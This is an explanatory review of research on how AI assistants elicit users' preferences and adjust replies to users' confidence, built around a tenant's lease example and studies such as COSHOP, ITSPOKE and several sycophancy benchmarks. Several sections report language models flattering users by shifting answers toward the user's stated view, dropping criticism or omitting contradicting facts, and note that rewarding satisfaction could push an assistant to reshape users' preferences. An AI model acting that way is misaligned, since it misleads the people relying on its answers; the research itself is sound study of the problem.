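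Saracay and colleagues tested these assumptions on 25 people, recruited by word of mouth, who imagined shopping for a sweater. Most were young, and only seven called themselves very familiar with sweaters. Each person answered questions about ten features, including price, neckline, material and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help got it and could then answer again.

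All 25 people asked for help at least once. Eleven (44%) asked for examples on some features and explanations on others, and the other 14 asked for only one kind of help. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of which features need explaining.

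The study is good evidence that ordinary shoppers often can't answer a direct question about what they want, but weaker evidence that the help caused them to form preferences. It had no group that just heard the question again, and some people might have answered the second time anyway. People also chose which help they received, so the study doesn't show that examples work better than explanations for a given feature. Any written answer counted as a preference, and nobody checked whether it lasted or led to a sweater the person liked.

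### Shopping with simulated users

COSHOP, a benchmark by the same researchers, tests whether assistants can help COPREF users choose clothes, films or books. It has 100 simulated users for each category, each based on a real customer's records. The target is the last item that customer bought or, for films and books, rated highly. The catalogues hold about 27,000 to 39,000 items.

The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue by itself and writes a report recommending five items. The simulated user picks one of them, relying only on the preferences she has formed by then. The pair succeeds if she picks the target, so the assistant has to find the right item and teach her enough to recognise it.

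When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a complete list of the user's preferences at the start, its accuracy was 94.3%. With COPREF users it was 27.6%. Averaged over the three areas, the five models did as follows:

| Model | Preferences the user had formed by the end | User picked the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 19% |
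| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 16% |

Only part of the fall came from users who couldn't answer questions. In a version where users could answer any question, GPT-5.2 still reached only 57.0%, because it had to learn their preferences within a short conversation. Its accuracy dropped to 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

The models mostly failed to teach. Their instructions summarised the three types of feature, but the median number of explanations was zero for every model. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm things they had already said. The models showed examples but often described only the features the user had mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with ones that listed every feature, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Giving models the user's past purchases or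 ratings did not noticeably help.

Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that make these scores hard to interpret. Some differences make the task too easy, since a COPREF user needs only one suitable example or explanation to form a preference and then never changes her mind. Others make it too hard, because the researchers inferred each feature's type from how often the customer had chosen it in the past, not from what the customer knew. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 readers, and whether a garment has a hood is an experience feature for 97 of 100 shoppers, although most real people could say what they want in both cases without help.

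The scoring also depends on another language model, which reads the assistant's messages and decides which features they mention. It interpreted only 74% of questions correctly, compared with 94% of items, so some good questions probably earned no credit. The 27.6% shows that the model rarely taught these simulated users what they needed to know, but it doesn't show how often real shoppers would end up with the wrong sweater. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

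### Language models that ask the questions

Older elicitation systems chose from a fixed set of questions or comparisons. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model asks open-ended questions of its own and uses the answers in later decisions. The paper notes that users have "fuzzy" preferences and can't fully observe their own minds, and suggests that a good question can raise considerations they wouldn't have thought to mention in a prompt.

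Later researchers trained models to ask better questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started with complete profiles of film viewers and removed one piece of information at a time, beginning with the most specific. For each piece, a model wrote a question that would recover it. They then trained a smaller model on these steps in reverse, so it learned to ask about genres before directors. This order may suit undecided users, because broad questions are often easier to answer. A simulated viewer whose profile contains no answer says "I don't know", which the researchers take to mean that the viewer has no specific preference. But a real viewer might say this because she needs to see a few trailers before she can decide.

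*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to help users who can't yet say what they want. Each simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific. For example, one user knows that she wants a poem about an animal but hasn't realised that she wants it to be about a pet, let alone a cat. A user discovers a wish when the assistant asks about it directly or shows her something that satisfies it, but only if she has already discovered the broader wish above it. Near misses also help, as the wrong guesses of Taylor's librarian did. The model earns a point for every wish the user discovers and loses up to one point for an overlong reply.

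Telling models to help users discover what they wanted had mixed results. Llama 3.1 asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3 offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Training raised Qwen3's score to 45.2%. The best trained version alternated between offering several options and developing one of them. A version trained only by imitation kept offering options and scored 34.9%, no better than the untrained model.

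Kim and colleagues also tested the approach on 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen3. With the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person. The results fit the simulations but add little evidence. Some people found the trained model's options overwhelming or "a bit standardised".

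### Deciding whether to ask or answer

Without special instructions, language models tend to answer even when a question has several meanings. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,832 search questions, more than half of them ambiguous. One was "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", which has different answers for the recording and the tour. The models rarely asked which was meant. Each model then wrote ten answers, compared them, and decided whether to reply, ask a question or decline. It was supposed to ask if the answers addressed different readings of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 59.1% to between 68% and 70%, depending on the instructions. For some models, most of the gain came from declining, and deciding when to ask and when to decline remained difficult.

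This method reacts to ambiguity but ignores what is at stake. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the rule from the worked example and subtract a cost *c* for each question. The assistant asks the best question if

*V_after − V_now − c > 0*,

where *V_now* is the expected value of acting immediately and *V_after* is the expected value of acting once it has the answer. A language model supplies the probabilities. It lists what the user might want, says how likely each possibility is, imagines the possible replies to a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, and estimates the probabilities again after each reply.

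The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%, whether the choice is trivial or serious. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which naming an animal correctly earned one point and diagnosing a disease correctly earned ten. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their rule scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. Across four kinds of task and several penalty sizes, their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

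*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to judging questions. In its benchmark, an assistant makes a plan while a person holds some of the relevant facts. For each fact, a program calculates how much worse the plan could be if the assistant never learned it, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. Some of the hidden facts make no difference to the plan, so the benchmark can detect assistants that ask about everything.

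In most of this work, the person answering already knows the answer. The instructions for the simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) assume that the user knows what they meant. The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives one detail at a time and objects to vague questions, so a model can't succeed by asking "Can you tell me more?" Neither simulation includes a user who understands the question but hasn't decided on an answer.

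The rule could handle such a user if the assistant applied it to examples and explanations as well as questions. Suppose a direct question takes the tenant 0.2 points of effort and half of all tenants answer "I don't know". Its net value is 0.5 × 2.4 − 0.2 = 1.0. Comparing photographs and costs of the two flats takes 0.5 points of effort but leaves only 15% of tenants undecided. Its net value is 0.85 × 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.54, so the assistant should show her the comparison first. These figures are invented, and an assistant would have to learn the real ones from experience with its users.

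Users can also control when and how often the assistant asks them questions. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without waiting for a request, suggests letting people set an "asking budget", postpone questions or name situations in which the assistant shouldn't interrupt. The paper also argues that not every preference has to become predictable. If the tenant likes to decide on Friday evening where to eat, there is no benefit in predicting the choice on Thursday.

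### Helping to form a preference or supplying one

COPREF and DiscoverLLM both describe users who form preferences during a conversation, but their simulations fix those preferences in advance. When the assistant explains lyocell, for example, the COPREF user always ends up wanting the target item's fabric. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers discovering preferences but not constructing them, so the assistant can only bring out wishes users were already disposed to have. Real users may start with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they come to want.

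In the worked example, an assistant that finds out what each tenant cares about scores 9.6 on average. If it could persuade every tenant to care most about price, it would score 10, because tenants who care about price are easier to satisfy than those who care about comfort. A developer who rewarded the assistant for users' final satisfaction would therefore be rewarding it for changing their preferences, even if they didn't intend to. Counting the wishes that users discover has a similar weakness, because with real people, a wish the assistant has just created looks the same as one it has helped someone discover.

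Users may not notice the difference either. Some of the people who tried DiscoverLLM said it "knew my needs" or "anticipated what I was thinking". They may be right, but people might say the same after adopting a suggestion.

An assistant can also supply a preference by relying on an old one stored in memory. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 scenarios in which the user faced a choice that depended on values, and counted how often they told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. With neutral notes in memory, the models did this in at most 3% of answers. With a planted preference in memory, the share rose to 95% for DeepSeek, 80% for Gemini and 38% for GLM, while two other models stayed at 5% or below. An assistant with a note from last month about what the tenant likes could therefore tell her whether to move without explaining the trade-off.

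Fischhoff and colleagues point out that people look for cues when they work out what they want, and that those cues may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative. Staying silent is therefore not neutral, because the tenant still has other cues, such as the letting agent's brochure. They also argue that people are more likely to learn what they want if they understand what is shaping their conclusions. The assistant could therefore tell the tenant why it chose these two flats to compare and which considerations it left out.

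Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture and call for a "building code". Preference reversals suggest that one rule should be to ask in more than one way. The assistant could ask the tenant which flat she would choose and, later, how much extra rent the new one would be worth to her. If the answers agree, her preference probably doesn't depend much on how she is asked. If they conflict, the assistant should tell her rather than quietly pick one.

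The tenant should also be able to correct what the assistant concludes about her. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that describes inferred preferences in plain language. After a user chooses between two films, for example, it might suggest that they like emotional depth, and they can accept, remove or change the suggestion. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, such edits could make the system better at predicting other choices, and people preferred the resulting profiles. But if the assistant tells the tenant that she values comfort, she may start choosing as though she does, and the description will then predict her choices partly because it influenced them.

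If a user's answer keeps changing with how the assistant phrases the question, the accurate entry in its user model is "undecided" rather than her latest answer.

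## Changing the reply to fit the user's confidence

The four combinations of confidence and correctness call for different replies. Suppose the assistant has the tenant's lease, and she has told it that her notice period is 60 days. It could write:

| | The lease says 60 days | The lease says 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **She is sure** | "Yes, 60 days. Here is a draft of your notice." | "Your lease says 30 days, not 60. Here is the clause. Many leases do ask for 60, so it's an easy mistake to make." |
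| **She is unsure** | "Yes, 60 days. Here is the clause. The 60 days start when your landlord receives the notice." | "It's 30 days. Here is the clause." |

If a tenant is sure but wrong, the assistant corrects her and explains how she could have made the mistake, because she has to give up a belief. An unsure tenant who is right gets a detail that helps her use the clause, because a bare "yes" may leave her as doubtful as before. The assistant tells both tenants the same number of days, since that depends only on the lease.

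### The ITSPOKE experiments

The longest-running test of this idea is ITSPOKE, a spoken physics tutor from the University of Pittsburgh. The basic version confirms a right answer and moves on, but explains the physics after a wrong one. The adaptive version also explains the physics when the student is right but unsure. In an example from *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014), a student says "gravity" as though asking a question. The tutor confirms the answer and then explains that gravity is the only force acting on the man in the problem.

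Earlier recordings had suggested that adapting replies to students' confidence might help them learn. Forbes-Riley and Litman, in *Does Treating Student Uncertainty as a Learning Impasse Improve Learning*, report that students learned less when more of their answers were wrong but didn't sound unsure (a correlation of −0.40). They found a similar but less reliable link for answers that were right but unsure (−0.37). But in an experiment with another tutor, SCoT, reminding students of earlier points or paraphrasing their answers clearly improved learning when SCoT did it after every answer, but not when it did so only after detecting a hedge, an "um" or a long pause.

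In the first ITSPOKE experiment, in 2006 and 2007, a hidden person judged whether each answer was right and whether the student sounded unsure, so that software errors couldn't affect the results. Sixty students worked through one problem. One group got the extra explanation after right answers that sounded unsure, and another got explanations only after wrong answers. A third group got them after wrong answers and a random 15% of right answers, to check whether any benefit came from the timing or just from more teaching. All three groups learned, but none learned significantly more than the others. Forbes-Riley and Litman thought the single problem, which took 20 to 25 minutes, was too short.

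*Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) describes another experiment, run in 2007 with 81 students and five problems. A fourth group got more complex replies, which varied with both the correctness and the certainty of the answer. *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models* (Drummond and Litman, 2011) reports that only the group given the simple extra explanation learned more than the others. This is the best evidence that adapting to doubt can help, but it depended on a human listener. In earlier recordings, that listener's labels had matched another labeller's only moderately well (a kappa of 0.62).

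Litman and Forbes-Riley (2009), in *Spoken Tutorial Dialogue and the Feeling of Another's Knowing*, used the same 81 students to examine what went with learning. The share of unsure answers did not predict it, but the match between certainty and correctness did. They counted an answer as a match if it was right and didn't sound unsure, or wrong and unsure, and calculated

*(matches − mismatches) / all answers*.

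The average was 0.59, so about 80% of answers matched. Students with higher scores did better on the final test, even after the researchers allowed for the students' initial knowledge (a correlation of 0.42). This suggests that an assistant shouldn't judge its success by how rarely its users sound unsure, though it doesn't show that improving the match would improve learning.

In 2008, software replaced the hidden person for 72 students. Their average score rose from 51.0% before tutoring to 73.1% after it, about 45% of the possible improvement. *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) reports that the adaptive version did better than two non-adaptive ones, but that the difference was significant only for a subset of students. Later papers from the group leave out this qualification. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of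 an Automatic User Disengagement Detector* (Forbes-Riley, Litman and colleagues, 2012), for example, states that responding to uncertainty significantly improved task success.

Forbes-Riley and Litman blame the modest result mainly on the detector, because its errors left students with fewer of the extra explanations than planned. Drummond and Litman later tested a similar detector, trained on the 2007 recordings, on 53 of the automatic system's students. Its accuracy, averaged over sure and unsure answers, was 54.6%, where guessing would give 50%, and its F1 score was 54%. The tutor's detector was a different type of model and also looked for hedges, so it may have done better. Adding recordings from the automatic system raised the F1 score to 66–68%.

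The next trial again used a hidden person, and tested responses to disengagement as well, such as when students gave bored or careless answers. *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012) analysed 38 students. Those whose tutor adapted only to doubt gained 65% of the possible improvement, and those whose tutor also adapted to disengagement gained 58%. The difference was not significant. Both figures are well above the 38% gained by 21 students who used a non-adaptive version in 2007. But the 2012 study left out one student from each group whose score had fallen, and the researchers call the comparison with the earlier experiment "tenuous".

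The 2014 trial used software again, with 67 students. The table shows each group's average share of the possible improvement, with the number of students in brackets:

| The tutor adapted to | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement and doubt | 53.2% (23) | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) |
| Disengagement only | 51.4% (22) | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) |
| Neither | 46.6% (22) | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) |

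The three overall averages did not differ significantly (p = 0.62). Adapting to doubt as well as disengagement added 1.8 points, but with so few students the true effect could plausibly range from 12 points worse to 16 points better. The trial can't show what adapting to doubt achieves by itself, because no group had a tutor that adapted only to doubt; the researchers had already tested that version. An earlier version of the detector had an F1 score of 68%, but Litman and Forbes-Riley had not yet measured the version they used.

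The results for men and women conflict with earlier ones. *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2009) reports that in the 2007 data, women learned best from one of the adaptive versions, while neither version helped men learn more. In 2014, men seemed to benefit. Litman and Forbes-Riley suggest that men may benefit when a tutor adapts to disengagement but not when it adapts to doubt. But each group had only 7 to 16 people, so a few unusual students could have produced either pattern. An assistant therefore has no good reason to treat men's doubts differently from women's.

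Tutors built on language models may be better at recognising doubt, but they still have to respond to it well. *TutorMoments*, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, replays moments from real tutoring sessions that teachers picked out as decision points, and tests whether a model's response suits each one. A replay can't show whether a student learns more, so a direct test of ITSPOKE's idea would have to give real students the same tutor with and without adaptation to doubt. Even a clear success might not fully apply to the tenant, who wants to get her notice right and may not want to learn tenancy law.

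### When the user's confidence changes the answer

ITSPOKE adapted to doubt by changing how much it explained, but not whether it called an answer right. An assistant can also make the mistake of changing its answer because the user sounds sure. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls one version "certainty matching", in which a model matches the user's confidence even when the evidence warrants more or less.

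To measure the effect of stated confidence, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, gave models 3,900 test questions and 800 unfinished conversations. For the conversations, the models had to predict an outcome, such as whether a negotiation would end in a deal. A simulated user suggested an answer and, in some versions, claimed to be about 20% or 80% sure of it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the suggestion was wrong:

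| Task | Model | User "20% sure" | User "80% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting outcomes | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 49.1 |
| Predicting outcomes | Mistral 7B | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| Predicting outcomes | Mixtral 8x22B | 35.3 | 36.3 |
| Predicting outcomes | Qwen2 72B | 17.4 | 20.2 |
| Answering questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| Answering questions | Mixtral 8x22B | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Answering questions | Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 20.3 |

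The 2024 models that Sicilia and colleagues tested lost almost as much accuracy when the user was only 20% sure of a suggestion as when the user was 80% sure. The difference was always less than three points, although the paper concludes that user confidence plays a critical role. If a well-calibrated user is 20% sure that a deal will happen, it probably won't, so the models should have leaned away from the suggestion.

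Users would have had trouble spotting the problem. Only 1.5% of the explanations the researchers examined mentioned the user's suggestion, and people did not find explanations written after a wrong suggestion significantly less convincing than others.

The same paper introduces SyRoUP, a method that leaves the model's answer alone and corrects the estimate of how likely it is to be right. The usual method, Platt scaling, starts with a raw signal *Z*, such as the probability that the model gives to its own words, and converts it into a probability *P* of being right:

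*log(P / (1 − P)) = αZ + β*.

The values of *α* and *β* come from a set of earlier answers. SyRoUP adds two adjustments, *aₖ* and *bₖ*, for each kind of message *k*:

*log(P / (1 − P)) = (α + aₖ)Z + β + bₖ*.

The four kinds are no suggestion, a suggestion without a stated confidence, a suggestion with 20% confidence, and one with 80% confidence. Suppose the usual method gives an answer a 50% chance of being right, but the model has often been wrong after "20% sure" suggestions. If *aₖ* is zero and *bₖ* is −0.8, SyRoUP lowers the estimate to 31%. The assistant could then warn the user or check the answer again.

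SyRoUP helped mainly when the simulated users were well calibrated. With these users, the version based on the probability of the model's own words explained 5.0% of the variation in whether predictions were right, while the usual method did slightly worse than always guessing the average. When users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, SyRoUP explained only 0.2%. An assistant would therefore need some information about its user's calibration before relying on this method.

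Newer models also respond to how sure the user sounds. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested six models on 500 examples of each of three tasks. The models judged whether people in Reddit posts had behaved badly, chose the better of two answers, and answered yes or no to debate questions. Each prompt ended with a user leaning toward or against a particular answer, in words ranging from "maybe" to "certain". The SWAY score is

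*S = log₁₀(P₊ / P₋)*,

where *P₊* is how often the model gives that answer when the user leans toward it, and *P₋* is how often it does so when the user leans against it. A score of 0 means that the user's view makes no difference, and 0.3 means that the model gives the answer twice as often when the user favours it. For Mistral Large 3 and the Reddit posts, the scores were:

| User's certainty | Plain statement | "Consider that..." |
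|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 0.54 (3.5 times as often) | 0.27 (1.9 times) |
| Probably | 0.68 (4.8 times) | 0.51 (3.2 times) |
| Certain | 0.70 (5.0 times) | 0.64 (4.4 times) |

The scores generally rose with the user's certainty, but even a "maybe" had a large effect. Mistral was the most easily swayed model on this task, with an average score of 0.52, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least, with 0.13. On the debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to lean against users who sounded certain (−0.35), so their confidence still affected its answers. None of these questions has an agreed answer, so the scores measure how easily users sway a model, not how often they lead it to a wrong answer.

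Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on more than 42,000 questions with definite answers, using 21 ways of presenting a right or wrong suggestion. "I am very sure" and "I am not very sure" were among the wordings that made the most difference, although they mattered less when the suggestion was wrong. Writing "we think" and asking what "we" think did the most harm, cutting accuracy from 57% to 28% when the suggestion was wrong. Users' claims to be experts made almost no difference. This is a poor way to weigh evidence, since real expertise is usually a better reason to believe someone than a confident tone.

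The suggested answer itself may matter more than how confidently the user states it. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two in an experiment and finds that, for short factual answers, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the stated answer. That would explain why Sicilia and colleagues saw so little difference between 20% and 80%. If so, deleting "I'm sure" from the tenant's message would help little. The assistant would do better to look up the notice period without seeing her "60 days", and compare the two afterwards.

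Telling a model not to be sycophantic is unreliable. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests on debate questions, this instruction helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more, and it helped least when users sounded certain. Giving models ten worked examples, in which the model considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, worked better. With these examples, Claude Opus 4.6's score for users who sounded certain fell from 1.40 to 0.02, but Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned even further against users.

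### Adapting manner without changing content

An assistant can adapt its tone, order, length and emphasis to the user's confidence. It shouldn't change the factual answer, or its stated probability that the answer is right, unless the user's confidence is evidence about the facts. For example, if it has only a blurred photograph of the lease and is 80% sure that the clause says 30 days, it should report 80% to both a sure tenant and an unsure one, though it might explain to the sure tenant why it disagrees with her.

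It is harder to judge a reply that leaves something out. If the tenant already knows that the notice must be in writing, omitting this saves her time. But if the assistant omits the clause that contradicts her because she sounds certain, she will go on believing something false, even though every sentence in the reply is true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* therefore counts it as sycophancy when a model leaves out a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable. A developer could check for this by comparing what a sure tenant and an unsure one would believe about the notice period after reading their replies.

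Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, show how to test for changes in content separately from changes in tone. They gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, first as a story about someone else and then as the user's own. A language model, checked against human judges, labelled whether each reply implied that the person had acted wrongly, ignoring politeness and sympathy. When the story was the user's own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical judgements and Llama 3.3 dropped 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were much rarer.

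Telling the models how the user had been feeling increased the effect for most of them, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. The experiment didn't vary how sure users were, but the same method would work for that. A developer could send the tenant's question once with "I'm certain" and once with "I'm not sure", then compare only the notice periods in the two replies.

### When a user's confidence is evidence

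An assistant should sometimes consider how sure its user is. Confidence is evidence for a claim if people tend to be surer when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose some tenants say their notice period is 60 days, and 80% of those who are right say they are sure, compared with 40% of those who are wrong. If a tenant says she is sure, the odds that she is right double. If the two percentages were equal, her confidence wouldn't change the odds.

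The assistant has the most reason to adjust its reply to a user's confidence when the user has seen something it hasn't. For example, a tenant may have signed an amendment last spring that changed her notice period, while the assistant has only the original lease. If she says she is certain the notice period is now 30 days, the assistant should take this seriously, even though the original lease specifies 60. It should also ask why she is sure. She might answer "I signed a new page in April", which she can check, or "My friend's lease says so", which is little reason to change the answer.

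A user's confidence adds much less if it comes from evidence the assistant already has. If she is sure because she read the same clause as the assistant, it shouldn't count that clause twice, although she may have read a blurred word more accurately. If she is sure only because the assistant told her so yesterday, it should give her confidence no extra weight. This can easily happen, since an ordinary chatbot in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) behaved much like one told to confirm users' guesses.

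A change of answer is therefore not always sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's belief as possible evidence and compares a model's estimates in three situations: with no outside opinion, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If the model's estimate moves further for the user than for the third party, the extra movement points to sycophancy. But the user's opinion may deserve more weight than a third party's when the question is about her own flat. A model also has more reason to change an answer it was unsure of, so *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) separates conformity that comes from a model's uncertainty from its baseline sycophancy.

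Models can also give a user's evidence too little weight. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models information supporting the right answer after the models had answered wrongly. Llama 3.1 corrected 60.7% of its errors when the information came as a reference note, but 53.9% when the same words followed "I think". Gemma 3's correction rate fell further, from 59.8% to 44.7%. A tenant who writes "I think the amendment says 30 days" may therefore have more trouble correcting the assistant than one who pastes in the page.

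Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to evidence. In one test, Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep its right answers when users objected without giving evidence. It gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors about 50 points less often when users gave real evidence. Training for both goals together reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) reward resistance to pressure and faithfulness to the evidence separately, and report up to 17 points less sycophancy on a test where the user suggests an answer. Developers need to test for both kinds of error, because a model that has learned only to resist pressure might keep telling the tenant "60 days" after she has shown it the amendment.

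## Weighing the user's confidence against the assistant's

Suppose the tenant's notice period is either 30 or 60 days. She is 70% sure it is 60. The assistant, which has only a blurred photograph of the lease, is 80% sure it is 30. If her confidence is based on evidence the assistant doesn't have, such as her memory of signing the lease, the assistant needs a way to combine her confidence with its own.

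### Thresholds and odds

The simplest method is for the assistant to keep the user's answer if her confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise use its own. With a threshold of 65%, it would accept the tenant's answer of 60 days, and with a threshold of 75%, it would tell her 30 days. This rule doesn't account for how sure the assistant is. If the photograph were so blurred that the assistant was only 55% sure, it would still overrule her at the 75% threshold, even though her answer would be more likely to be right.

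The other method is to multiply odds. The tenant's 70% gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of 60 days, and the assistant's 80% gives odds of 1 to 4. If both are well calibrated and err independently, and if the two periods were equally likely to begin with, the combined odds are

*7/3 × 1/4 = 7/12*,

which is a probability of about 37%. The assistant should therefore still say that 30 days is more likely, but with 63% confidence instead of 80%.

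With two equally likely answers, multiplying odds always favours whoever is more confident. Using the assistant's own confidence as a threshold would give the same answer, but it wouldn't show how much doubt remains. Suppose giving too little notice would cost the tenant 1,200 dollars, and a lawyer would settle the question for 300. Acting on "30 days" has an expected cost of 240 dollars at the assistant's 80% confidence, but about 442 dollars at the combined figure, so the lawyer is worth paying only in the second case.

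The result also depends on the tenant's calibration. If only 60% of the claims she puts at 70% are true, her 70% should be treated as odds of 3 to 2. The combined odds then fall to 3 to 8, and the probability of 60 days falls from 37% to 27%.

Multiplying the odds can also count background knowledge twice. Suppose three in four local leases require 60 days, and both the tenant and the assistant have already allowed for this. The assistant then has to divide the combined odds by the starting odds of 3, which gives 7/36, or a probability of 16%. The figure is low because the tenant's 70% is less than the 75% that would apply to any local lease, so whatever she remembers about her own lease must point slightly toward 30 days.

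A system can use a person's judgement without asking how confident they are. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) instead used a record of how often people mistake one kind of object for another, and multiplied those rates by an image classifier's calibrated probabilities. On a set of distorted photographs, people were wrong 10.0% of the time, the classifier 11.1%, and the combination 6.6%. As few as ten labelled examples were enough to set up the method.

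Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much people's confidence ratings improve the accuracy of combined human and AI answers. They had 145 people classify distorted photographs and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, then combined their answers with those of five image classifiers. When the combining method already used the classifier's confidence, adding the person's raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. The gain reached five points on the most distorted images when the method had neither the classifier's confidence nor a record of typical errors. Asking users how sure they are is therefore most useful when the assistant has little other information about which answers are likely to be right.

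### When both make the same mistakes

The tenant and the assistant could make the same mistake if both relied on the same outdated web page about tenancy law. The table shows how much this matters for 100 questions on which the user is 70% sure and the assistant is 80% sure. Both are right exactly as often as they expect, and only the overlap between their errors changes:

| Overlap between errors | Both right | Only user right | Only assistant right | Both wrong | User is right when they disagree | Both are right when they agree |
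|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 40% | 100% |
| Independent | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 37% | 90% |
| Often wrong together | 65 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 25% | 81% |
| User wrong whenever assistant is | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0% | 78% |

If the user and the assistant are often wrong on the same questions, multiplying their odds gives the user's answer too much weight when they disagree and leads to overconfidence when they agree. Overconfidence is probably more dangerous, because a tenant whose answer the assistant confirms has little reason to check her lease.

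Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between people's and classifiers' judgements, compared with about 0.7 between two people's. As a result, adding a classifier could help a person more than adding a second person, even if the classifier was less accurate. But a mixed pair could beat both two people and two classifiers only if the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. Language models learn from what people write, so they may share more of their users' misconceptions than these classifiers did.

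An assistant helps most when it tends to be right where its user is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when a person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, the person can use the AI's predictions in a way that guarantees better decisions on average.

Users can also count shared evidence twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who treats an AI's advice as independent even though the person and the AI draw on some of the same sources. With little overlap, the advice still helps. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI is worse than none, and only a more capable AI makes up for the double counting. With high overlap, either the person or the AI would do better alone than the person does with advice. These are mathematical results, though Amin and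 colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

### Why calibration is not enough

Even when the user and the assistant are both well calibrated, going with whoever is surer can be less accurate than relying on either one alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that the same is true of any fixed rule for turning their calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, unless the rule practically always follows the same party.

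Here is such a situation, with 100 questions in each row:

| User | Assistant | User right | Assistant right | Surer party right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure | 70% sure | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 70% sure | 90% sure | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| 90% sure | 90% sure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% sure | 70% sure | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The user and the assistant are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the user is right on 180 of the 200 questions where she is 90% sure. Each gets 320 of the 400 questions right, but following whichever of them is surer gets only 310 right. The rule fails because how often the user is right when she is 90% sure depends on how sure the assistant is, and calibration averages over that difference.

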